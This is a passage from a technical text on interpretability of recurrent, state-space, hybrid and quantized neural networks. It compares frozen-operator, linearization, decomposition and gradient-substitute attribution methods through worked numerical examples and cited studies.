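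Schneider and colleagues suspect that the core is too simple to play the role of attention in a transformer, and that the full block is a better counterpart. Their results fit this explanation. But they are weak evidence that the matrices describe how Mamba computes, because one can subtract the outputs of any two networks, even if neither has a useful matrix, and because the version that worked better also changed which components the network duplicates.

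### A case where the network does compute attention

*Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence. It proves that a gated linear recurrent network can exactly implement linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax. Linear self-attention multiplies each token's value by its key, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the current query. In the recurrent network, the input gate forms the products of keys and values, one group of units adds them up without forgetting, another group holds only the current query, and the output gate multiplies the sum by the query.

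Then they trained a network with 100 hidden units to imitate a linear attention layer with four inputs. They could remove 86 of the units afterwards without changing the network's function, which left 14, the fewest their theory allows. Ten of these stored the products of keys and values, and four stored the query. They also checked that the network combined these quantities as attention would, including on inputs unlike the training data.

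The attention weights in this network correspond to operations that can be found in its units. But the network was tiny and was trained to imitate an attention layer. The result shows that training can produce such a solution, but it doesn't show that large language models use it.

### What an average over channels hides

A matrix over positions has one number for each pair of tokens, but a token in a real model has hundreds or thousands of channels. Averaging weights across channels can hide a token's contribution. Suppose an earlier token contributes to a later one with weight 0.5 in one channel and −0.5 in another. The average weight is zero, but if the earlier token's values in those channels are 2 and −2, it contributes 1 to each.

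*LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) avoids this by calculating the whole vector that one token contributes to another. It applies the gate and the output layer that mixes the channels to this vector, and only then reduces it to a number, such as its length.

They tested this on small models that copy a string of 50 tokens, where they expected each copied token to draw mainly on its original. On Mamba-2, average precision was 0.86 using the vectors' lengths and 0.49 using hidden attention from the core. On Mamba-1, the scores were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.36. In a German-to-English translation test with human word alignments, the smaller Mamba-1 model had an error rate of 0.46 with vector lengths and 0.84 with hidden attention, each at its best layer.

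These results support keeping the channels separate, but some of the improvement may come from including the convolution and gate, which the baseline, the core matrix, left out. In the same translation test, combining all layers raised the vector method's error rate to 0.68, compared with 0.50 for *MambaLRP* (2024), a relevance propagation method for Mamba.

Pitorro and Treviso say that the SiLU after the convolution prevents an exact decomposition, because the SiLU of a sum differs from the sum of the SiLUs. In the example above, the convolution's second output is 2, made of 1 from the current input and 1 from the previous one. The SiLU of 2 is 1.762, but they approximate it by applying the SiLU to each part separately, which gives 0.731 twice, or 1.462 in total. Freezing the sigmoid at 0.881, its value at 2, gives each part 0.881 and recovers the full 1.762, so the decomposition can be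 exact without changing the model.

They instead removed the activation and trained the model further. This reduced the decomposition error to zero, from an average of 0.57 per layer in the last third of the network. The alignment error rate fell only from 0.47 to 0.46, another case where a large difference in exactness had little effect on the benchmark.

### When the coefficients change

The implicit attention matrix also omits how each token affects the coefficients. In the three-step example, suppose the second input rises from 1 to 1.5 and the new token makes the layer forget more, so that $a_2$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The old matrix predicts that the third output will rise from 4.8 to 5.25. It actually falls to 0.18 + 1.35 + 3 = 4.53, because forgetting more of the first token lowers the output by more than the larger second input raises it.

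This matters for a model whose input determines what stays in its state. A word such as "however" might add little to the state itself but greatly reduce the influence of earlier words. A frozen matrix shows that reduction but doesn't attribute it to "however".

One way to test the matrix is to delete selected entries and run the rest of the network. In the example, deleting the entry that links the first input to the third output would lower that output from 4.8 to 3.9. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) adapted this kind of intervention from transformers to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, and used it to trace how factual information moves between tokens and layers.

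### Gated DeltaNet

Many recent models use Gated DeltaNet, whose state is a matrix $S_t$ that stores values under keys. Before writing a new value, the layer removes some of what it has already stored under a similar key. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), which deals with fast code for such layers, gives the update as

$$S_t = S_{t-1} M_t + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad M_t = \alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top), \qquad o_t = S_t q_t.$$

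Here $k_t$, $v_t$ and $q_t$ are the key, value and query, $\alpha_t$ is a number that controls general forgetting, and $\beta_t$ controls how strongly the layer erases and writes. The update is linear in the state, so the same substitution as before gives

$$o_t = \sum_{s \le t} w_{t,s}\, v_s, \qquad w_{t,s} = \beta_s\, k_s^\top M_{s+1} \cdots M_t\, q_t.$$

Each pair of positions still has one weight, but it now depends on how the keys between them overlap. Suppose the first key and the final query are both (1, 0), with no general forgetting and $\beta = 1$. If the second key is (0, 1), the first value keeps a weight of 1. If the second key is (0.6, 0.8), the first value's weight falls to 0.64 and the second value has a weight of 0.6. If the second key is also (1, 0), it erases the first value completely.

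The analyst again has to decide what to freeze. Freezing the keys, queries and gates attributes the output to the values alone, even though a token's key can erase an earlier value. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) separates erasing from writing, which adds another input-dependent factor that a frozen operator would hold constant.

### Attribution in hybrid models

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with fewer softmax attention layers. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 attention layers. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains such models without freezing the gates, keys or queries. It runs the model twice on the same response, once with the original context and once with chosen context tokens masked, and divides the difference in the response's log-probability among those tokens.

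When both factors of a product change, the method multiplies each factor's change by the average value of the other. Suppose masking changes the retention coefficient from 0.5 to 0.9 and the old state from 2 to 1. The retained amount falls from 1 to 0.9, a difference of 0.1. Taking each change as the original value minus the masked value, the state's share is its change of 1 times the average coefficient of 0.7, or 0.7. The coefficient's share is its change of −0.4 times the average state of 1.5, or −0.6, so the two shares add up to 0.1. Freezing the operator at its value from the original run would give a difference of 0.5, because it leaves out the coefficient's opposing effect.

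Liang and colleagues use secant slopes between the two runs instead of derivatives at a single input, and propagate them through the network in one reverse pass. For the complete Gated DeltaNet recurrence, they calculate the contributions with the two runs in both orders and average them. The token scores then add up to the measured difference.

On Qwen3.5-9B, DeltaTrace did better than FlashTrace, an earlier attribution method, on 9 of 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks by one deletion score. This score measures how fast the response's probability falls when the highest-ranked tokens are masked. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, DeltaTrace found all the supporting facts in 95.8% of examples, compared with 58.3% for FlashTrace. When the model had to retrieve eight keys at once, DeltaTrace did worse than FlashTrace on the deletion tests but still found slightly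 more of the relevant text.

The deletion tests somewhat favour DeltaTrace because they mask tokens the same way as DeltaTrace's reference run. The comparison on the hybrid model lacks a frozen-operator baseline, so it cannot show how much crediting the gates improves the results.

### Recurrent layers that direct attention

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, a causal study of hybrid models, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave models a dictionary of eight key-value pairs and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, an attention layer looks up the answer, and the three recurrent layers just before it determine which key it looks for. A frozen operator can miss how the recurrent layers affect this lookup.

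They ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, then copied these recurrent layers' output at the final position from the first run into the second. The model then answered the first run's question in 99% of cases, and the attention layer's focus shifted to the corresponding dictionary entry. Copying the recurrent state just before the final token worked equally well, while copying the input to these layers at the final token had no effect. The recurrent memory therefore carries the information about what to retrieve.

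Zeng and colleagues also separated the three recurrent layers' effect on the query from their effect on the keys. They measured the attention layer's preference for the correct entry as a difference in log attention. This preference fell from 5.45 to 1.36 when they computed only the query without the recurrent layers, and to 4.80 when they computed only the keys without them. The recurrent layers thus act mainly by changing the attention weights, which a frozen operator holds constant. Rerunning the copying experiment with frozen weights would leave attention on the original entry and miss the main effect.

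The mechanism also appears in Granite 4.0, an IBM model family that uses Mamba-2. Removing the relevant layers from two Granite models left retrieval accuracy at 1% and 0%, while replacing them with layers from Qwen models gave 92% and 94%. Fitted linear maps connected the models, and no model weights were changed. Replacing the layers with only a fitted linear map gave at most 24%, so the recurrent computation was necessary.

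Replacing the first block of recurrent layers in Qwen3.5-9B with one fixed linear map, applied to each token separately, left retrieval accuracy at 100% but raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 44.7. A single matrix can thus describe a block adequately for one task without capturing its general behaviour well.

Removing the three layers that direct the lookup did not lower Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy in the main test either. The attention layer's weight on the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers recovered the answer. A frozen operator cannot predict this recovery because it keeps the later attention weights at their original values. In the 27-billion-parameter version, several blocks together direct the lookup. Copying them together redirected 98% of answers, but removing them left accuracy at 100%.

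## LSTM, GRU and tanh networks

In older recurrent networks, unlike Mamba, the state itself passes through a nonlinear function at every step. The simplest of them mixes the old state with the new input and applies tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

$$h_t = \tanh(z_t), \qquad z_t = W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b.$$

The LSTM and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), which were standard in language processing before transformers, add gates but keep a tanh in every update. Making them linear therefore requires fixing the gates and also replacing each tanh with its own gain at every step. An input from 50 steps back has passed through about 50 of these gains. Each gain may be slightly off on a different input, and an error of 5% per step in the same direction grows to a factor of 11 after 50 steps.

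### One gain per step

Let $G_t$ be the diagonal matrix of secant gains at step $t$, with entries $\tanh(z)/z$. (As $z$ approaches zero the ratio approaches 1, so 1 is the natural value there.) The update becomes $h_t = G_t(W h_{t-1} + U x_t + b)$. Starting from a zero state and substituting each step into the next gives

$$h_t = \sum_{s \le t} (G_t W)(G_{t-1} W)\cdots(G_{s+1} W)\,G_s\,(U x_s + b).$$

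The matrix in front of $x_s$ is the block of the effective operator that belongs to step $s$.

In the scalar network $h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, with $h_0 = 0$ and two inputs equal to 1, the first step applies tanh to 1 and returns 0.762, so its gain (output divided by input) is 0.762. The second step applies tanh to 0.5 × 0.762 + 1 = 1.381 and returns 0.881, so its gain is 0.638. The first input contributes 0.638 × 0.5 × 0.762 = 0.243 to the output and the second contributes 0.638, which add up to 0.881. The slopes of tanh at these two points are 0.420 and 0.224. Using the slopes instead of the gains gives contributions of 0.047 and 0.224, which add up to 0.271 rather than 0.881.

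Slopes and gains can give opposite results about how long a network remembers an input. The network $h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t)$ works as a switch. After a single input of 1, followed by zeros, its state climbs to 0.957 and stays there. The frozen operator, built from the gains, attributes the whole state to that first input, however long ago it came. Measured by the slopes, the input's influence shrinks to about a sixth of its previous value at each further step, so almost none remains after ten steps.

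Each description correctly predicts the effect of one kind of change. If we halve the first input, the state still settles at 0.957, as the slopes predict, while the frozen operator predicts half that value. If we reverse the input's sign, the state settles at −0.957. The frozen operator predicts this, but the slopes predict no visible change.

### Freezing the gates of an LSTM

An LSTM keeps a memory vector $c_t$ beside its state. With $\odot$ again standing for multiplication entry by entry, the update is

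$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t), \qquad g_t = \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g).$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much memory survives, the input gate $i_t$ how much of the candidate $g_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the memory shows. All three come from sigmoids of the current input and the previous state. Holding them at their recorded values and unrolling the memory gives

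$$c_t = \sum_{s \le t} (f_t \odot \cdots \odot f_{s+1}) \odot i_s \odot g_s.$$

An LSTM's memory is a weighted sum of past candidates, and the weights have the same form as Mamba's implicit attention matrices. But each LSTM candidate also depends on the previous state through a tanh, so the weight on candidate $s$ does not by itself give the weight on input $s$.

The difference can reverse the ranking of two inputs. Suppose a one-cell LSTM receives an input of 1 at each of two steps, with candidate weights of 1, no bias, and recorded gates $i_1 = i_2 = 0.5$, $f_2 = 0.9$ and $o_1 = 0.8$. The candidates are 0.762 and 0.859, and they contribute 0.343 and 0.430 to the final memory of 0.772. But part of the second candidate came from the first input through the hidden state. Tracing that part back, with the second candidate's tanh gain of 0.666, attributes 0.439 of the final memory to the first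 input and 0.333 to the second.

For the whole layer, let $F_t$, $I_t$ and $O_t$ be the gates as diagonal matrices, $G_t$ the gains of the candidate's tanh and $H_t$ the gains of the output's tanh. Then

$$c_t = \big(F_t + I_t G_t V_g O_{t-1} H_{t-1}\big)\,c_{t-1} + I_t G_t (W_g x_t + b_g).$$

The first term in the large brackets carries memory forward directly, and the second carries it through the state and the next candidate. Leaving out the second term gives the simple weighted sum, which treats the candidates as if they were inputs.

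A GRU has no separate memory. It computes $h_t = (1-u_t) \odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde h_t$, where $u_t$ is the update gate and $\tilde h_t$ is the candidate state. The candidate is the tanh of a weighted sum of the input and the old state, with the old state first multiplied by a reset gate $r_t$. If $U_t$ and $R_t$ are the diagonal matrices of $u_t$ and $r_t$, and $V$ is the candidate's recurrent weight matrix, the step matrix is $(I - U_t) + U_t G_t V R_t$.

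How the gates behave in trained networks affects how far these frozen weights can be trusted. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained character-level models on *War and Peace* and on the Linux source code. Several forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost all the time, so their cells were nearly perfect accumulators. One cell tracked whether the text was inside quotation marks for about 230 characters, although training passed gradients back only 100 steps. Over 230 steps, a cell with a constant forget gate of 0.999 keeps 79% of its content, while one at 0.99 keeps 10%. A small change in the gates on a new text can therefore change the weight on a distant candidate several-fold.

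### Linearization around fixed points

Another approach gives up exact reconstruction and looks for places where the network itself is nearly linear. A fixed point is a state $h^*$ that the update maps back to itself under a constant input $u^*$. For small deviations from it, the network follows its Jacobians:

$$h_t - h^* \approx J_{\text{rec}}\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + J_{\text{inp}}\,(u_t - u^*),$$

where $J_{\text{rec}}$ contains the derivatives with respect to the state and $J_{\text{inp}}$ those with respect to the input. The eigenvalues of $J_{\text{rec}}$ give the factors by which deviations grow or shrink at each step.

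In the scalar network with weight 0.5, the fixed point for zero input is $h = 0$, and the linear version around it is $0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$. After two inputs of 0.1, the linear version gives 0.150, close to the network's true output of 0.149, but after two inputs of 1 it gives 1.5, while the true output is 0.881. Zhu (2025), in *Unified Sparse-Matrix Representations for Diverse Neural Architectures*, writes a recurrent layer as one fixed triangular matrix with the same weights as the linear version, and applies the nonlinearity after the multiplication. For the two inputs of 1, applying a single tanh at the end gives 0.905, which still differs from the true 0.881.

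Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned the idea into a method for trained networks. Their networks run in continuous time, $\dot x = F(x)$. Starting from states that the network visits, they search for states that minimize $q(x) = \tfrac12|F(x)|^2$, half the squared speed. A minimum where $q = 0$ is a fixed point, and one where $q$ is small but positive is a slow point. Linearization can also work around a slow point if the linear term is larger than both the constant term $F(x)$ and the quadratic term.

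They tried it on three tasks.

- A network of 1,000 units had to remember the last sign received on each of three channels. The search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and stored the eight possible memories, while saddles, stable in every direction but one, lay between them. When the researchers raised an input pulse gradually from 0 to 1, the state passed closer and closer to a saddle and then went over to the new memory.
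- A network of 200 units generated sine waves at 51 frequencies. The linear system at each fixed point predicted the right frequency, although the oscillations ran far from the fixed point. The linear term was still at least twice the quadratic one. Since the linear systems are unstable and would spiral outward forever, the nonlinearity must be what limits the wave's size.
- A network of 100 units averaged the last two input pulses. It stored them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points.

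In the averaging task, Sussillo and Barak also replaced the network with a series of linear systems, always using the one from the nearest slow point. This tests faithfulness directly, because the linear systems have to carry out the computation themselves. After a new pulse, they have to store that pulse and move the previous one back a place. They stored the new pulse well, with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but moved the previous one less accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.074. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.08 and 0.27 on pulses between roughly −1 and 1.

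#### Sentiment networks

*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019) analysed LSTMs, GRUs and simpler recurrent networks trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. In an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, about 500 approximate fixed points lay along a line. Positive words pushed the state one way along the line and negative words pushed it the other way, and the state hardly moved between such words. The slowest direction of decay had a time constant of about 1,000 words, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of 0.999, and the next two slowest had time constants of about 100 words.

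Over a single step, the linear system at the nearest fixed point was wrong by about 10% of the state's length. Over many steps the trajectories diverged, and the linearized LSTM classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% worse than the LSTM, so the task is nearly linear, and the linearized LSTM fails because its approximation errors accumulate.

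The line of fixed points explains how the network counts good and bad words but not how it handles "not bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020), Maheswaranathan and Sussillo found that words such as "not" and "extremely" push a GRU's state off the line for several steps. While it is there, the input Jacobian is different, so the same word has a different effect. This is operator variation, and it is large enough to reverse what a word contributes. They modelled the change as

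$$J_{\text{inp}}(h) \approx J_{\text{inp}}(h^*) + \sum_{p=1}^{P} \big((h-h^*)^\top m_p\big)\,A_p,$$

with fixed directions $m_p$ and fixed matrices $A_p$. Three terms captured 98% of the variation across the modifying words.

The researchers then removed the state's component in the modifier directions at every step, which disrupted the handling of context but left the counting of positive and negative words intact. They also built a simple word-counting model with modifiers added, which reached 95.63% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 93.57% for plain word counting and 95.84% for the GRU. The linear description works well here, but only after the researchers let the operator change with the state in a measured way. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) has since applied fixed-point analysis to networks that recognize what a user wants.

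### Switching linear systems

Two of the practical problems are deciding which fixed point to use at each moment and stopping the errors from accumulating. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, handle both during training. Alongside the recurrent network they train a linear system with its own state $a_t$:

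$$a_t = e_t + J_{\text{rec}}(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J_{\text{inp}}(e_t)\,(u_t - u^*), \qquad e_t = E(a_{t-1}).$$

A small auxiliary network $E$ computes the expansion point $e_t$. The training loss penalizes task errors by both systems, expansion points that are not fixed points, and distance between the two systems' states.

On a three-channel memory task and a task that adds up one of two noisy signals, the linear system ran for all 25 steps of new trials and stayed close to the network. Its errors were much smaller than those of ordinary fixed-point linearization, even though Smith and colleagues gave the ordinary method the true state at every step. They also used the system to model recordings of 202 neurons in a monkey reaching through a maze. It used the same matrix at every time step of every trial, so one linear system described the whole movement.

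These errors were measured on a network that training had pushed toward linearity. In the memory task, an ordinary GRU has stable memories with saddles between them, while the jointly trained one has eight marginally stable points. When Smith and colleagues started the joint training from the finished weights of an ordinary GRU, its fixed points changed in the same way, so the switching system cannot describe the original GRU. In the other two tasks the fixed points changed little, so the switching system probably also describes networks trained in the usual way. Comparing the fixed points before and after joint training is the obvious way to check whether the description carries over.

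### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, split an LSTM's state on a given sentence into two parts, $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$, where $\beta_t$ comes from a chosen phrase alone and $\gamma_t$ holds everything that involves other words. Both parts go through the network together.

The method divides a tanh's output among its inputs by adding the inputs one at a time, measuring how much each changes the output, and averaging over all orders. In the scalar network, the second tanh receives 0.381 from the old state and 1 from the new input. Adding the state first gives the state a share of 0.363 and the new input 0.518, while adding the new input first gives them 0.120 and 0.762. The averages are 0.241 for the state and 0.640 for the new input, almost the same as the 0.243 and 0.638 from the secant gain.

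The two rules give very different shares when inputs cancel. If a tanh receives 2 and −1.9, it returns 0.100. The secant gain is nearly 1 and gives shares of 1.99 and −1.89, both outside the range of tanh. Averaging over orders gives 1.01 and −0.91. Removing the −1.9 would raise the output by 0.86, so the averaged share is a much better guide to the effect of removal.

The method multiplies out the product of a gate and the value it scales. Suppose the input gate is 0.7, with 0.3 from the phrase and 0.4 from other words, and the candidate is 0.6, with 0.5 from the phrase and 0.1 from other words. Their product is 0.42. The phrase alone accounts for 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and the remaining 0.27 goes to $\gamma$. Freezing the gate would instead give the phrase 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, which includes the effect of other words on the gate. Murdoch and colleagues do not split the output gate, because doing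 so did not improve their results.

On film reviews, the method's word scores correlated at 0.76 with the weights of a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, compared with 0.72 for integrated gradients. On Yelp reviews, the correlation was 0.52, below the 0.56 of an older LSTM decomposition. The method did best at finding long phrases whose sentiment opposed the review's overall label. On a scale where 1 means complete separation of positive from negative phrases, it scored 0.74, compared with 0.61 for plain gradients and 0.33 for integrated gradients.

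These tests compare the scores with human labels and with another model, so they measure how sensible the scores look more than how well the scores describe the LSTM. The LSTM was more accurate than a bag-of-words logistic regression (87.2% against 83.2%), presumably because it treats some words differently. A faithful score should show those differences.

Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, measured the method's reconstruction error on a language model and found that the two parts summed to the logits with a mean relative error below $10^{-5}$. They point out that this check misses errors in how the method divides credit between the phrase and its interactions. Changing the words outside the phrase can change $\beta$, although $\beta$ should contain only the phrase's own contribution. Their measure of how strongly two words interact depends on this division,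 and it fell as the words grew further apart in the sentence's syntax, which suggests that the division carries information. Measuring how much $\beta$ changes when the other words change would test the division directly.

### How far each description reaches

Because the scalar network with weight 0.5 is small, it is easy to compare its linear descriptions on inputs they were not built for. The table gives the final state for four pairs of inputs. The gains and slopes come from the run on (1, 1), and 0.895 is the fixed point for a constant input of 1.

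| Description | (1, 1) | (1.1, 1.1) | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live network | 0.881 | 0.905 | 0.762 | 0.149 |
| Frozen gains | 0.881 | 0.969 | 0.638 | 0.088 |
| Slopes along the run | 0.881 | 0.908 | 0.834 | 0.638 |
| Linearized at $h = 0$ | 1.500 | 1.650 | 1.000 | 0.150 |
| Linearized at $h = 0.895$ | 0.886 | 0.908 | 0.867 | 0.690 |

For the slopes, the table adds the predicted change to the original output.

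In the table, the frozen gains are correct only for the recorded run. Deleting the first input leaves the second tanh less saturated and raises its gain from 0.638 to 0.762, but the replay misses this change because its gains are frozen. Contextual decomposition also mispredicts the deletion here, attributing 0.241 to the first input, about twice the 0.120 by which the output falls. Both methods therefore describe only the recorded run, and any prediction they give about an edit needs to be checked separately on the live network.

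A linearization approximates the network well near its own fixed point but poorly near the other one. For a trained network, I would trust it to show what the state stores and how fast that information fades, since the interventions on sentiment networks support such findings. I would not trust it to replace the network over a long text, because the linearized LSTM did so badly.

### Networks that are affine by design

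One can also avoid the problem by removing the nonlinearity from the update. The input switched affine network of Foerster, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Input Switched Affine Networks*, has a separate matrix and bias for every character:

$$h_t = W_{x_t} h_{t-1} + b_{x_t}.$$

The state is then exactly the sum of one contribution from each earlier character and one from the initial state. The contribution of character $s$ is its bias multiplied by the matrices of all later characters. The matrices for any text are known in advance, so no recording is necessary.

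Suppose "a" has matrix 0.5 and bias 1, and "b" has matrix −1 and bias 2. Starting from zero, the text "aab" gives states of 1, 1.5 and 0.5. The three characters contribute −0.5, −1 and 2 to the final state. Deleting the first "a" changes the final state from 0.5 to 1, exactly the result of subtracting that character's contribution of −0.5. The tanh network failed the same test, returning 0.762 when its frozen operator predicted 0.638.

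Deleting a later character also changes the contributions of the characters before it, because its matrix acts on them. One can compute the new contributions exactly from the same matrices.

Foerster and colleagues use this to explain individual predictions. After "annual reve", their network predicts "n", for "revenue", but without the contributions of "annual" it predicts "r", for "reverse". They also trained a 35-unit version to count nested brackets and found a change of coordinates in which every step of the counting is visible in the matrices.

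How well the affine network compares with an LSTM depends on the task. On Wikipedia text with 27 symbols, an affine network with 1.28 million parameters needed 1.58 bits to encode each character, and an LSTM of the same size needed 1.59 (lower is better). A fully linear network, with one matrix for all characters, needed 3.1, so most of the affine network's performance comes from using a different matrix for each character. With 80,000 parameters, the affine network needed 1.92 bits and the LSTM 1.85. With pairs of characters as symbols, the affine network needed 3.55 bits per pair and the LSTM 3.4, because each of the 729 possible pairs requires its own matrix, so the matrices have to be small. On a larger news collection, the best affine network reached 1.36 bits per character with 41 million parameters, and the best LSTM reached 1.1 with 44 million.

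## Quantized networks, whose gradients are zero

Most networks store and compute their numbers with 16 or 32 bits each. Quantization saves memory and energy by rounding these numbers to a short list of allowed levels, such as the 16 levels that 4 bits can represent. The rounding function is called a quantizer. It can round a network's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while running), or both. *Learning Quantized Neural Nets by Coarse Gradient Method for Non-Linear Classification* (Long, Yin and Xin, 2020) treats weight and activation quantization as two fairly independent problems. They affect operator recovery very differently, because a network with rounded weights is still an ordinary network with slightly different weights, whereas rounding the activations makes the network a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere.

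### Rounding only the weights

Suppose a layer multiplies its two inputs by 0.83 and −0.36 and adds the results. Rounding the weights to multiples of 0.25 gives 0.75 and −0.25, so for inputs of 2 and 1 the output changes from 1.30 to 1.25. The layer is still linear in its inputs, and its gradient is (0.75, −0.25). In a transformer with rounded weights, attention, normalization and gates still work the same way, and one can freeze them as before. The resulting linear operator is exact for the rounded model but differs from the original model's operator.

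This explains why the detached Jacobian could work on a 4-bit version of Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in Golden's first preprint. Golden gives reconstruction errors by arithmetic precision, not by model, and the later *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* covers models only up to Qwen 3 14B. The 70B result shows that the method can handle a compressed model of that size, at least for the one sentence about the bridge out of Marin. It doesn't test rounded activations, which would make the gradients vanish. It also doesn't compare the compressed model's operator with the original's, so it doesn't show how much of the computation compression preserves.

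Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, compared attributions across three precisions in five language models. They ran integrated gradients on reading-comprehension questions and called a neuron salient if its score was more than 0.8 times the highest in its layer. They then counted the salient neurons in the first, middle and last layers.

| Model | 4-bit | 8-bit | 16-bit |
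|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 1,104 | 1,154 | 966 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4,942 | 5,100 | 4,693 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,393 | 1,279 | 1,280 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3,765 | 3,878 | 4,111 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,113 | 1,479 | 1,487 |

The two smallest models have more salient neurons after quantization, while two of the three larger ones have fewer. Singh and Sajjad suggest that rounding adds noise, which smaller models offset by using more neurons. With only five models, the pattern could also be due to chance. The count in Mistral's first layer fell from 513 to 142 at 4 bits, although Singh and Sajjad report no drastic change overall. The counts don't show whether the same neurons stayed salient, or whether the salient neurons affected the answers.

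A language model can also explain its answers in words. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) tested these self-explanations in six models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, quantized with methods that round only the weights. Quantization lowered the quality of the explanations by up to 4.4% and their faithfulness by up to 3.9%. In a study with 48 participants, ratings of coherence and trustworthiness fell by up to 8.5%.

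One of their faithfulness tests asks the model to edit a text so that its own answer changes, then checks whether the answer changes. On one dataset, the full-precision Qwen 2.5 7B succeeded 64.8% of the time, and all five quantized versions did slightly better (65.4% to 68.6%), so quantization isn't always harmful. These results concern what a model writes about itself, which may have little to do with how it computed the answer, so they are only indirect evidence about operators.

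### Rounding the activations

The running example here is a quantizer that rounds to the nearest multiple of 0.5:

$$Q(x) = 0.5\,\mathrm{round}(x/0.5).$$

It returns 1.0 for every input between 0.75 and 1.25, so its derivative at $x = 0.8$ is zero.

The chain rule multiplies the derivatives along each path through a network, and a single quantizer on the path makes the product zero. If every path contains a quantizer, the entire Jacobian is zero and a gradient map of the image is blank. The zero Jacobian is correct, because a tiny change in the input leaves the output unchanged, but it does not help explain why the output is 1.0.

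Integrated gradients, which averages gradients over several steps, doesn't help either. As $x$ goes from 0 to 0.8, the output jumps from 0 to 0.5 at 0.25, then to 1.0 at 0.75. The derivative is zero everywhere else, so the method attributes nothing to an input that raised the output by 1.0.

A partly quantized network can be more misleading, because its gradient looks normal. Suppose a layer adds its rounded output to its input, as in $y = x + Q(x)$. At $x = 0.8$, the output is 1.8 and the derivative is 1. The gradient times the input is 0.8, which is the contribution of the $x$ term alone. The attribution map of a deep network with such layers would show only the paths that skip the quantizers.

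### The straight-through estimator

Training by gradient descent needs a nonzero slope, so engineers use the real quantizer in the forward pass but replace its derivative in the backward pass with that of another function. This substitution is called the straight-through estimator, and the simplest choice of function is the identity, which has a slope of 1. *Understanding Straight-Through Estimator in Training Activation Quantized Neural Nets* (Yin, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea to the perceptron of the 1950s. The paper calls the result a coarse gradient and points out that this is not the gradient of the training loss, and generally not of any function.

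Yin and colleagues studied a small network with binary units and random inputs. They proved that using the slope of a ReLU, or of a ReLU cut off at 1, in place of the zero gradient leads training downhill on average. Using the identity function's slope can fail near certain local minima. In their image experiments, a poor choice of slope pushed training away from a good solution toward a worse one. For classes of data that lie at right angles to one another, Long and colleagues proved that training works with any substitute function that is zero for negative inputs and has a slope between two positive limits for positive inputs.

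This tolerance is convenient for training, but it leaves the choice of attribution open. Long and colleagues use a quantizer that rounds positive numbers up to the next integer, so an input of 0.8 gives an output of 1. For the 2-bit version, two of the substitutes they allow have slopes of 1 and 0.77 at that input. Multiplying these slopes by the input gives attributions of 0.8 and 0.61. We can't use successful training to choose between them, because training works with both substitutes, and neither attribution equals the output of 1.

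The errors also build up across layers. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) shows that substitute slopes can distort a gradient's direction as well as its size, and more so in deeper networks. The analysis covers gradients with respect to weights, but gradients with respect to inputs pass through the same slopes.

Ordinary automatic differentiation makes a similar substitution. Numbers with 16 bits are also rounded, so a network that uses them is strictly a step function with very small steps. The software ignores the steps and differentiates the smooth formula. This rounding accounts for Golden's larger reconstruction errors in 16-bit arithmetic. The steps are much larger with 8-bit integers. With 127 positive levels, rounding can change a number by up to 0.4% of the largest value, which is 4% of a number one tenth that size.

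### Four ways to avoid the zero

Each of the following remedies replaces the zero slope at every quantizer in the network. Multiplying the layers together, or replaying the network, then gives an operator.

**Secant gains.** The secant gain is the ratio of output to input, which at 0.8 is 1.0/0.8 = 1.25. The operator built from these gains reproduces the output exactly, with no constant for the rounding. But any input between −0.25 and 0.25 rounds to zero, so its gain is zero and the operator omits everything that contributed to that input. Just above 0.25, the gain jumps to nearly 2. It varies less for larger inputs, staying between 0.8 and 1.33 for those that round to 1.0. In a binary network, where a unit returns 1 or −1 according to the sign of its input, the gain is 100 at an input of 0.01 and 1,000 at 0.001. At an input of exactly zero, the unit needs a constant term, as the plain sigmoid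 does.

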